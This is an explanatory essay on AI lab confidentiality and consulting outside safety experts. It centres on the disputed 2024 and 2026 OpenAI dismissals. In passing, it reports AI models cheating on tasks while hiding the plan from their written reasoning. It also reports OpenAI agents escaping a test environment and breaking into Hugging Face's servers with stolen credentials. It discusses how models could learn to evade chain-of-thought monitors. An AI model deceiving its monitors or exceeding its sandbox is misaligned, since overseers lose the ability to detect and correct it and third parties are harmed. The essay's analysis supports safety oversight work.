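# When AI researchers should share confidential lab information with outside experts

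## What AI labs keep confidential, and how information leaves them

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models, keep much of their work secret, and their employees promise in writing not to reveal it. Employees who work on safety test models before release, look for dangerous behaviour and try to find its causes. Someone who could help them may work at a university, a competitor or an outside assessor (an organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, that examines a lab's models under an agreement with the lab). Asking that person for help can mean revealing something the employee has promised to keep secret.

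Suppose a safety researcher is testing an unreleased model. The previous version wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and when it cheated on a task, a reader could usually see the plan in that reasoning. The new version cheats about as often, but its written reasoning no longer shows the plan, and the researcher does not know why. A scientist elsewhere has spent a year on the same problem and could probably narrow down the cause in an afternoon. But to ask a useful question, the researcher would have to reveal that the new model exists, what the test found and what changed in training.

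*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a real drop of this kind in OpenAI's Astra models. One of the three had worked to identify its root cause. OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before the letter, in a dispute over how they handled sensitive information.

The drop was in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two conditions for it. Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Because a human does the reading, the result is a lower bound on what monitors in general could catch. Some failures go undetected even when both scores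 are good, such as when a model plans a safe answer in writing and then gives a harmful one.

Safety researchers care about this property because it gives early warning. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a cross-industry paper, written reasoning can expose a model's unwanted goals before the model acts on them, and can show that a test is broken or that the model knows it is being tested. The same paper calls this opportunity fragile. A model might learn that someone reads its reasoning and start to hide it, or a training penalty on long reasoning might lead it to skip important steps. An outside expert trying to explain a drop would therefore ask early on about training, which is one of the subjects labs guard most closely.

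### Six kinds of confidential information

Confidential information is anything an employee has promised the lab not to reveal, regardless of how much harm revealing it would do. That harm can range from a competitor learning a supplier's price to a criminal obtaining a dangerous model, so it helps to sort the information by who would be harmed.

**Model weights** are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab. In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND described a theft of weights as direct access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Theft could also harm the public, since a thief can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI simulated such an attack on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, to find out whether retraining could give the model a high level of dangerous capability in areas such as biology or hacking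 (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Researchers seeking advice hardly ever need to share weights, because an expert can interpret a test result without them.

**Training methods and architecture** (the model's internal design) matter mainly to competitors, who could copy in weeks what took the lab months to work out. Labs disclose little about them. The December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave OpenAI a 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. OpenAI had published only a general statement that its data came from public sources, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers. The public has a smaller and less certain stake, since it could be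 harmed if a method that makes models more capable reached developers with weaker safeguards.

**Infrastructure and security details** range from harmless to very sensitive. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets, it included its approach to cabling, power distribution and cooling in data centres among those secrets, according to *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, so the list is evidence only of what xAI regards as secret. A cooling design is of interest to rivals, but releasing a description of the alarms around the model weights could help thieves and so harm everyone whom a theft of the weights would hurt.

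**Safety test results and incidents** are what safety researchers most often need to discuss. In July 2026 the assessor Irregular notified OpenAI that a misconfigured cybersecurity test had given OpenAI's models access to the public internet, and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. The same month OpenAI revealed a more serious case, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Releasing such information embarrasses the lab, but keeping it secret harms the affected company, which cannot respond to a break-in it does not know about. However, some test records may contain a working attack on software that nobody has yet repaired, or instructions for making a pathogen,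 and publishing those would directly endanger the public.

**Data belonging to customers or other companies** includes users' conversations and whatever an investigation turns up about another firm's systems. If this data were disclosed, the harm would fall on those it concerns. The lab's permission to share it may not be enough, because it belongs to someone else. The same applies to confidential information that employees bring from previous jobs. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts using a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI as misconduct.

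**Commercial plans** are the most ordinary kind of confidential information. xAI's claims included product roadmaps, vendor pricing and future research directions. Releasing them would hurt the lab and sometimes its suppliers. Safety advice seldom depends on them, except that an expert may need to know how soon a model will ship to recommend which test to run first.

Real documents mix these classes. The researcher's question about the cheating model contains a safety result, a training method and perhaps a release date, but no weights or customer data. Deciding how much to reveal therefore means checking each passage of the question, and some may be unnecessary.

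### Consultation, whistleblowing and leaking

Information can leave a lab in several ways, and people often describe all of them as leaks. Three features separate them.

| | Who receives the information | For what purpose | With whose permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultation** | A chosen outsider with relevant knowledge | To get advice, with the expectation that it goes no further | The lab's, when the employee follows its rules |
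| **Whistleblowing** | Someone with power to act, such as a regulator | To report suspected danger or lawbreaking | The lab's is unnecessary where the law or the lab's own policy protects the report |
| **Leaking** | Usually the press or the public | To make the information known, for any of many motives | Nobody's with authority to give it |

Suppose the researcher writes a two-page memo describing the new model, the rate of cheating, the loss of visible reasoning and the suspected change in training. If the researcher sends it to a scientist at METR with the lab's approval and asks what might explain the result, that is a consultation. If the researcher believes the lab is hiding a catastrophic risk and sends the same memo to the California Attorney General, that is whistleblowing. OpenAI's policy refers staff to the Attorney General's hotline for this purpose, and they need not tell the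 company in advance. Sending the memo to a reporter without permission is a leak, though European law protects disclosures to the media in limited circumstances.

The difficult case is the memo sent to the METR scientist without anyone's permission. The recipient and purpose are the same as in a consultation, but OpenAI's policy lists as misconduct any "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", which covers a trusted scientist and a newspaper alike. OpenAI has reason to base the rule on permission, because it can establish whether it gave permission but has only the employee's word for the purpose and cannot be sure that the scientist will keep quiet. However, a rule based only on permission ignores the large difference in likely harm between telling the scientist and telling a newspaper.

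Even well-intentioned leaks can harm the cause of safety. The technology news site The Information published an article about supposed new model architectures that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and his co-authors deny being its source and write that the article undermined their work on an agreement between companies to limit such architectures. A consultation on the same subject could have stayed among the people negotiating.

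### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

An employee's duty to keep quiet usually has two legal sources, one of which is the confidentiality agreement that new employees sign. These agreements tend to be very broad. The one at xAI covers "trade secrets, proprietary technology, inventions, mask works, ideas, processes" and more, as quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. An agreement that covers ideas and processes will include nearly anything a researcher would want to discuss, even observations of no commercial use.

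The other source is trade secret law, which applies to a narrower set of information. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. This can include the recipe for a training run, but not facts that every specialist already knows, even if an employee learned them at work.

A company can sue for both breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. In its *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, xAI alleged breach of the confidentiality agreement and misappropriation of trade secrets as separate claims. Information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret may still be covered by the contract, so an employee who shares a test result may be in breach even if they are right that it has no commercial value.

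The reasonable-measures requirement also affects how labs treat requests for outside help. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI attached employees' confidentiality agreements to show that it had taken such measures, as Beck Reed Riden notes. A lab that let its staff describe training methods to outsiders without a written agreement could find it harder to persuade a court that those methods were secret. This is one reason a legal department may insist on a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that lets someone receive secrets for a stated purpose and forbids passing them on, even when everyone trusts the recipient.

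None of this prevents employees from raising an alarm. In a January 2026 post about its policy, OpenAI (2026) says that employees may raise concerns, but that its agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Consultation falls between the two, because a researcher who wants help interpreting a result may be asking in order to find out whether there is a concern to raise.

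### Who inside a lab can give permission

OpenAI's published rules are clearer about who may hear a safety concern than about who may approve consulting an outsider. An employee can take a concern to a manager, the Compliance team or an anonymous reporting line. Compliance can refer it to senior leadership, a board committee or the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the safety of proposed releases. None of these steps gives the employee permission to consult an outsider. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors require advance written permission for disclosure, but the excerpts it has published name only "OpenAI" as the source of that permission, not a specific office.

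In most companies, the right person to ask depends on what the employee wants to reveal. A manager knows whether the question needs an outside answer, but can usually approve sharing only the team's own work. The legal department prepares the NDA and checks whether any of the material belongs to a customer. Security staff decide how the recipient may receive and store the material. Executives can settle disagreements between these departments and approve sharing something valuable, such as a training method that several teams developed.

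Above them is the board, which at OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and chief executive Sam Altman was a member. Four months later, the company made it an independent oversight committee that could delay a model's release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) does not list Altman among the committee's members.

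The committee's current role comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, not to the for-profit company that builds the models. It can in effect approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In these decisions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021.

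The committee oversees the company's safety and security practices, which would include a rule on consulting outsiders. It is therefore a sensible place to send a request for clearer rules, and Korbak and his co-authors addressed their letter to it, among other bodies. But a committee with these powers is unlikely to rule on whether one researcher may email one scientist, and the memorandum does not assign it that task.

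Without such a rule, employees have to guess whether a senior colleague's encouragement counts as permission, and they can lose their jobs if they guess wrong. According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed of his outside work, removed sensitive details from what he shared and understood that senior people supported it. OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", ABC News reports.

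Even a complete list of who may approve what would solve only part of the problem. The researcher with the cheating model can learn from a confidentiality agreement that the lab must consent before the memo goes to METR, but the agreement doesn't cover when the manager who receives the request should grant it. The manager still has to decide how serious the result should be, how valuable the scientist's answer should be, and what risk of exposure is acceptable in return.

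## The OpenAI dismissals of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers whom it accused of leaking or mishandling sensitive information. Three of them say they were working with outside experts in ways the company had long accepted. The disputes are largely about questions a manager could have answered beforehand, such as whether a document was fit to send and how freely an employee could talk to an assessor. Much of the public record consists of conflicting accounts from the two sides, and OpenAI holds most of the documents that could resolve them.

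### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document and memo

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed both him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. They could not establish what either man was accused of leaking.

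Aschenbrenner gave his own version that June, in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had written a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he told Patel, as NDTV quotes him. He said he had removed sensitive information first and that such sharing was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

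Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's objection to the document comes from Aschenbrenner. He says the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He argues that this wasn't secret, because OpenAI had already published its goal of solving alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) within four years.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo, which was separate from the document, because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He first showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful. He says OpenAI suffered a major security incident a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning. He says that when the company dismissed him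 several months later, it told him he would have received only another warning for the document if not for the memo.

Aschenbrenner also says that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him for his views on AGI and government involvement, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He thinks these questions suggest that OpenAI was looking for a reason to dismiss him. A company that suspected a leak might also ask them to find out who had a motive, though his opinion on government involvement would help little with that.

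OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. In July 2024, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It therefore remains disputed whether the document contained anything sensitive and how much the memo contributed to the decision.

Only the document raises a question about outside consultation, because the memo stayed inside the company. If the memo contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI punished an employee partly for reporting a security problem to his own board, and no rule about sharing with outsiders would justify that. If it did not, the case concerns only one line of text, as far as anyone has reported, shared with three people.

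### What each side said between 1 and 9 October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct.

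The Journal's sources were more specific. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation, which the early coverage did not name. Korbak named METR a week later, when he described the reason OpenAI had given him. His statement is evidence of what he says he heard in that meeting, but it does not establish that METR received anything it should not have.

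On 8 October the three posted their letter on X. They had addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company. Altman had committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to retreat from this.
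- OpenAI and other labs should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor, as long as they rely on monitoring for safety.
- OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

OpenAI replied on X the next day, saying it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also said keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

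OpenAI seems to have little quarrel with the recommendations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that it gave reporters an internal memo that "strongly" agreed with all of them. OpenAI said a research leader had circulated the memo the day before the letter appeared on X. The dispute is about what the three did. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed specific reasons for firing them.

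### Korbak: the contact person for an outside investigation

Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reports. By his account, nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing.

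OpenAI's replies do not fully match this account. The company told Forlini that it had found a number of violations by the three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The work with the evaluators may have been one violation among several, or the real problem may have been something else. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

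Nobody disputes that Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but it is unclear how far that permission extended. Suppose an investigator asks why a group of AI agents tried to hide what they had done. The logs show what happened, but a good explanation may depend on how the lab trained the agents, and perhaps on a technique that it is also using in its next model. The contact person has to decide, possibly during a call, whether the permission to discuss the incident also covers that technique.

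A lab can reduce this problem by writing down which subjects the investigation covers and whom the contact person should ask about other subjects. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. The policies, with their effective dates, and Korbak's messages to METR would be better evidence than either side's description of them.

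### Balesni: the organiser of cross-company work

Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, and had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies ever sharing, according to NPR.

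The approval he describes is broader than Aschenbrenner's. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives as well as his managers. OpenAI has not publicly said whether this is true. Emails from those executives could confirm that they supported the project, but an executive or board member can encourage an agreement between labs without reading or approving each document sent as part of it.

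The purpose of his work also made it difficult to redact documents before sharing them. Labs that want to agree not to build certain kinds of model have to describe those kinds precisely enough for others to tell whether a lab has kept its promise, but a precise description may reveal what the lab has been building. Some of the people who would have to join such an agreement also work for OpenAI's rivals, so a passage that is safe to share with a METR scientist, who has no competing product, may be valuable to them.

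### Wang: the programme manager with access to an executive's email

Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed because she had opened an executive's email, which has nothing to do with consulting outsiders.

According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it. IT failed to do so, and she could not remove it herself. Messages to the executive appeared among her own without any sign of which inbox they belonged to. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

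Most of this should be easy to check, because a request to IT normally leaves a dated ticket and an email system can usually record which messages someone opened and when. Her account would fit records showing one opened message and a prompt report, but not repeated visits over several weeks. Neither side has published such records, and OpenAI has not given its version of events.

Her account also fits badly with the first press reports, in which all three had allegedly passed information to an outside organisation. Either those reports were imprecise about her, or OpenAI suspected her of something that she says nobody raised with her. Her case therefore bears on consultation only indirectly, through the question of whether access that a company has failed to withdraw still counts as permission. The sensible answer is no, because she could open the messages but no longer had a reason to read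 them. By her own account she agreed, since she asked to lose the access.

It is harder to decide how a company should treat an accident. If employees see a colleague report a mistake within minutes and lose her job for it, the next person who makes one may say nothing. But OpenAI cannot accept every claim of an accident, since someone who read an executive's mail on purpose would probably also call it an accident.

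### Other contested facts

Several accusations concern all three researchers. The table gives the state of the public evidence when OpenAI replied to the letter on 9 October.

| Disputed fact | Who asserts it | Who denies it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three violated clear policies, more than once | OpenAI | The three, who say they kept to the norms of the time | OpenAI's published policy forbids unauthorised disclosure, but the company has not identified a particular violation |
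| They gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation | The Wall Street Journal's sources | Balesni denies sharing intellectual property; the letter says that none of them went beyond their jobs | No document or message |
| They were behind The Information's September article on a technique used in the Astra models | Nobody by name; the three answer it as one of the stories going round | The three | None linking them to it, though they had reason not to want it published |
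| They shared a board-level memo | Rumours, according to the letter | The three, who call it a mistaken assumption and say that OpenAI never raised it with them | None |
| OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its corporate interests | Balesni, and in similar terms Wang | OpenAI | Their roles and the timing, but no internal message giving this as the reason |

The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial. Two of the three had helped to investigate an incident that badly embarrassed the company, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. But 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that made the term popular, so supporting it did not set her apart. The company's case is no better documented in public, because it rests on an investigation whose findings OpenAI has described only in general terms.

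OpenAI may have decent reasons for saying so little. An employer that publishes the details of a dismissal can harm the former employee, invite a lawsuit and repeat the secret it accuses that person of revealing. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI gave him no details either, and these reasons do not explain that, since he already knew what he had said to METR.

### Can custom count as permission?

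Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 make much the same defence, that everyone worked this way at the time. This deserves to be taken seriously because most permission at work is tacit. Few researchers could do their jobs if they needed a signature before every call, and a manager who hears about a collaboration for months without objecting gives them good reason to think it acceptable. The employer has also benefited from the practice. If it then dismisses someone for conduct it used to accept, it punishes them under a rule they could not have known. As Korbak and colleagues write, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

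The weakness of the defence is that employees see only part of a custom. A researcher may see colleagues send drafts to friends at other organisations without knowing that one asked the legal department first or that another removed two pages. People also tend to copy the most relaxed version of a practice they have seen. A custom of sharing one kind of material, such as brainstorming documents, is little evidence that sharing another kind, such as the results of an internal investigation, is accepted. An informal habit that did little harm when a lab's models were weak may also become reckless once a description of the lab's methods could help a rival build something dangerous.

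OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the policies were still taking shape. Both may be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against unauthorised disclosure but no rule for an employee whose job is to answer an investigator's questions every day. The general rule doesn't help much then, because the dispute is about what the company had authorised.

Following custom is good evidence that an employee acted in good faith, which should count when a company chooses between a warning and a dismissal. But custom is a poor basis for deciding to send another document, because the employee cannot tell whether the company still accepts the practice.

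### Is it enough to remove sensitive details?

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they took out the sensitive parts before sharing. The researcher who wrote a document is often the best person to do this, because they know which numbers would let a competitor reproduce the work and which are only background. A lawyer might delete the one figure the outside expert needs and leave in a remark that reveals something about the training data.

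The line about AGI in Aschenbrenner's document can be read in two ways. He saw a date that anyone could work out, since a four-year goal announced in 2023 points to 2027. OpenAI could reply that a goal of solving alignment by a certain year is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and that readers of an internal document would learn which date the company actually plans around. This difference is real but small, and a company that treats such a line as grounds for dismissal should be able to explain who could have used it and for what.

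Authors also have trouble knowing what their readers have already heard. For example, a researcher might write a note about why a model's reasoning has become harder to follow, and remove every mention of architecture. In August the note might have revealed nothing, but after The Information's article about the Astra models appeared on 1 September, it could have confirmed to a competitor that the reported technique was real. Someone who follows what is already public and what other teams have shared might catch this, but the author, who has been looking at test results, probably would not.

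Removing details lowers the risk and shows care, but it can't replace a second reader. That reader wouldn't have to check everything. A note about an unreleased model usually needs checking, but a question about a published benchmark hardly does.

### Who should judge?

In both cases, the employees say they considered whether the material was sensitive before sharing it, and the company made its own judgment afterwards. Both sides had a stake in the answer. A researcher who wants help with a problem, or believes outsiders ought to know about it, will tend to judge the material harmless, while a company that dislikes what outsiders are learning will tend to judge it sensitive.

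OpenAI has a better claim than its individual researchers to decide what confidential information may be shared outside the company. It knows about its contracts with customers, other leaks that may be under investigation and attempts to break into its systems, while most of its researchers know little about these. It also has to answer for the consequences of sharing. If each employee could overrule the company whenever they were confident of their own judgement, partners would have little reason to trust its promises of confidentiality.

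That claim is much weaker when the company has to decide whether someone broke the rules. It then acts as accuser, investigator and judge, and the accused loses access to the evidence on the day they lose their badge. It therefore makes sense that the researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies. A person outside the management chain who could read Korbak's messages, Balesni's documents and the log of Wang's inbox could check OpenAI's account without publishing any of this material. That person could also notice if the researchers had left something out.

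### Do unclear rules deter legitimate work?

The three say that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. NPR quotes Wang as writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Earlier, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

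Both claims have little evidence behind them. Kokotajlo was talking about publication, not about asking an expert in private, and all four had left the company. Silence among current employees wouldn't prove much either, because people may keep quiet out of fear or because they have nothing to complain about. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of outside collaborations that staff propose, or a survey whose answers OpenAI's managers could not trace to individuals.

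Even so, there is good reason to expect such an effect. A researcher who misjudges the rules when consulting an expert bears nearly all the consequences and may lose their job, while most of the benefit of a successful consultation goes to the lab and the public. Someone who sees even a small chance of dismissal may therefore drop a question worth asking, and nobody will notice because unasked questions leave no record. Careful researchers are the most likely to hold back, though they pose the least risk to the lab.

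OpenAI says that it considers spirited debate about safety essential and does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. An employer in its position could add that a confidentiality rule is meant to have some deterrent effect. It would argue that the rule is working if the dismissals make researchers ask before they share, and that a lab that never enforced its policies would soon have no effective policies. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI wrote that its work depends on a great deal of trust.

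This argument is sound if employees know whom to ask and can expect an answer in time to use it. Otherwise, employees learn from a dismissal to avoid all outsiders, including those the lab would have been glad for them to consult. OpenAI could tell its staff which contacts it allows without disclosing why it dismissed anyone.

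## The arguments for secrecy and for outside scrutiny

A lab has to decide what its secrecy protects and what outside help is worth before it can tell its staff which outside contacts it allows. The case for secrecy rests on these premises: some lab information would help thieves, rivals or attackers; each person who receives it makes exposure more likely; nobody can undo a disclosure; and colleagues stop confiding in each other once secrets start to leak. Each premise is true of some of a lab's information, but a confidentiality agreement that covers every idea and process treats them as true of all of it.

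### What could a thief, a rival or an attacker do with it?

This worry is most justified for model weights, because someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while in 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

Training methods are less immediately useful to a thief than a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief still needs computers, data and engineers to apply a stolen method, but can use it in every later model, which can make it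 worth more than a stolen copy of one model.

Information that helps a rival does not always harm the public. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is now a standard technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained it before publication could have made all their later models more usable and better aligned. The inventors would have lost an advantage, but the public has some interest in a rival's models being well aligned too. Their report takes no position on which insights labs should share.

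Another objection to secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, because a widely used design will eventually become known, and because experts can find mistakes only in a design they can examine. By the same reasoning, a lab should be able to show an outside expert how it guards its weights or monitors its models. If a monitor fails as soon as an outsider understands it, it was already weak, and the lab is better off learning this from a friendly expert than from an attacker.

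Kerckhoffs's principle applies to secrets that protect something else, and it works because a key is small and easy to replace. A training method, however, is valuable in itself, and a lab cannot replace it after a leak. Some safety measures, such as false information that a security team plants to identify a leaker, also stop working once people know about them. A test designed to look unmonitored to the model may become useless if a description of it ends up in the next model's training data. The principle is therefore a good reason to let an outsider study how a monitor works, but not to hand out the exact test questions.

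Critics also say that labs use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. A lab can call both a failed safety test and a valuable training recipe confidential, and outsiders cannot tell which it is withholding. Governments that classify documents face the same complaint. Labs should take out dangerous details and share the rest, even if they could argue that embarrassing facts are often dangerous too. For example, a full record of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers might teach an attacker something, but the lab could share it without the details of the attack. A manager who refuses a request should be able to say who would misuse the information and how, because a refusal made just to keep the lab from looking bad protects only its reputation.

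### How much risk does one more recipient add?

In general, the more people work with an insight, the more likely it is to leak. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who take bribes and honest ones who say too much at a conference or over dinner. In a technique called elicitation, spies steer a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away secrets without noticing. AI researchers are vulnerable to it because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details count as secret. Some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

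An outside expert brings the same weaknesses as an employee, plus a laptop, an email account and perhaps a home office that the lab's security staff cannot inspect. Still, some of the best-documented thefts involve insiders. In 2025 the US Department of Justice released an indictment accusing a Chinese national employed by a large American technology company of uploading proprietary technical information before leaving to start another company. A ban on consulting outsiders would not have prevented the alleged uploads.

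The added risk also depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, and an outside expert has a 2% chance. If 500 insiders know it, adding the expert raises the chance of exposure from about 39% to 41%. If only four know it, adding the expert raises the chance from 0.4% to 2.4%, six times as high. This example uses invented numbers and assumes each person's risk is independent, but it shows why a lab might reasonably tell an expert about a technique that half the company uses and refuse to discuss one that four people know.

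The case for secrecy also depends on which attackers the lab could keep out in the first place. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, each intended to stop attackers with a certain amount of money, staff and time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to know-how, which is harder to protect because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

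| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one attack | Some of the rules it adds for protecting know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| **2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; staff get security training |
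| **3** | Criminal groups and malicious insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal sensitivity labels, and separate NDAs for separate subjects |
| **4** | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Reviews of publications, strict rules on foreign travel |
| **5** | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work, and no sharing outside approved places |

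Labs do not publish their security level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. If that is right, a major intelligence service could probably obtain a lab's training methods without a careless leak by a scientist at METR. Refusing a consultation would then mainly keep the methods from rivals and criminals. That still has value, but a lab that cites foreign spies to justify refusing should first be able to show that its own defences would keep them out.

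### Can anyone take a secret back?

A lab can close an outsider's account, but it cannot make anyone forget a method or delete every copy of a file. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had been offering its model to approved researchers, and Mistral had given access to an early customer, whose employee Mistral's chief executive blamed for the leak. Advocates of secrecy can fairly cite these cases, although both involved model weights rather than test results.

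Keeping quiet can do permanent damage too. If the researcher with the cheating model never finds out why its written reasoning stopped showing the plan, and the lab lets the model work unsupervised on its own successor, nobody may be able to undo the results. The fact that disclosures can't be taken back is therefore a reason to ask in stages rather than stay silent. The researcher can begin with a question that reveals little and add details if the expert needs them.

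Secrets also lose value with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an insight's shelf life, and note that some innovations give their owners an advantage for only a few weeks, others for years. Sytsma (2026) writes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that an AI capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Secrecy therefore mostly delays the spread of a capability. A year's delay in the spread of a method for designing pathogens could be very valuable, because governments could use the time to prepare. But hiding a model's existence for three more weeks is worth little if the lab is about to release it.

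### Do colleagues stop sharing when secrets travel?

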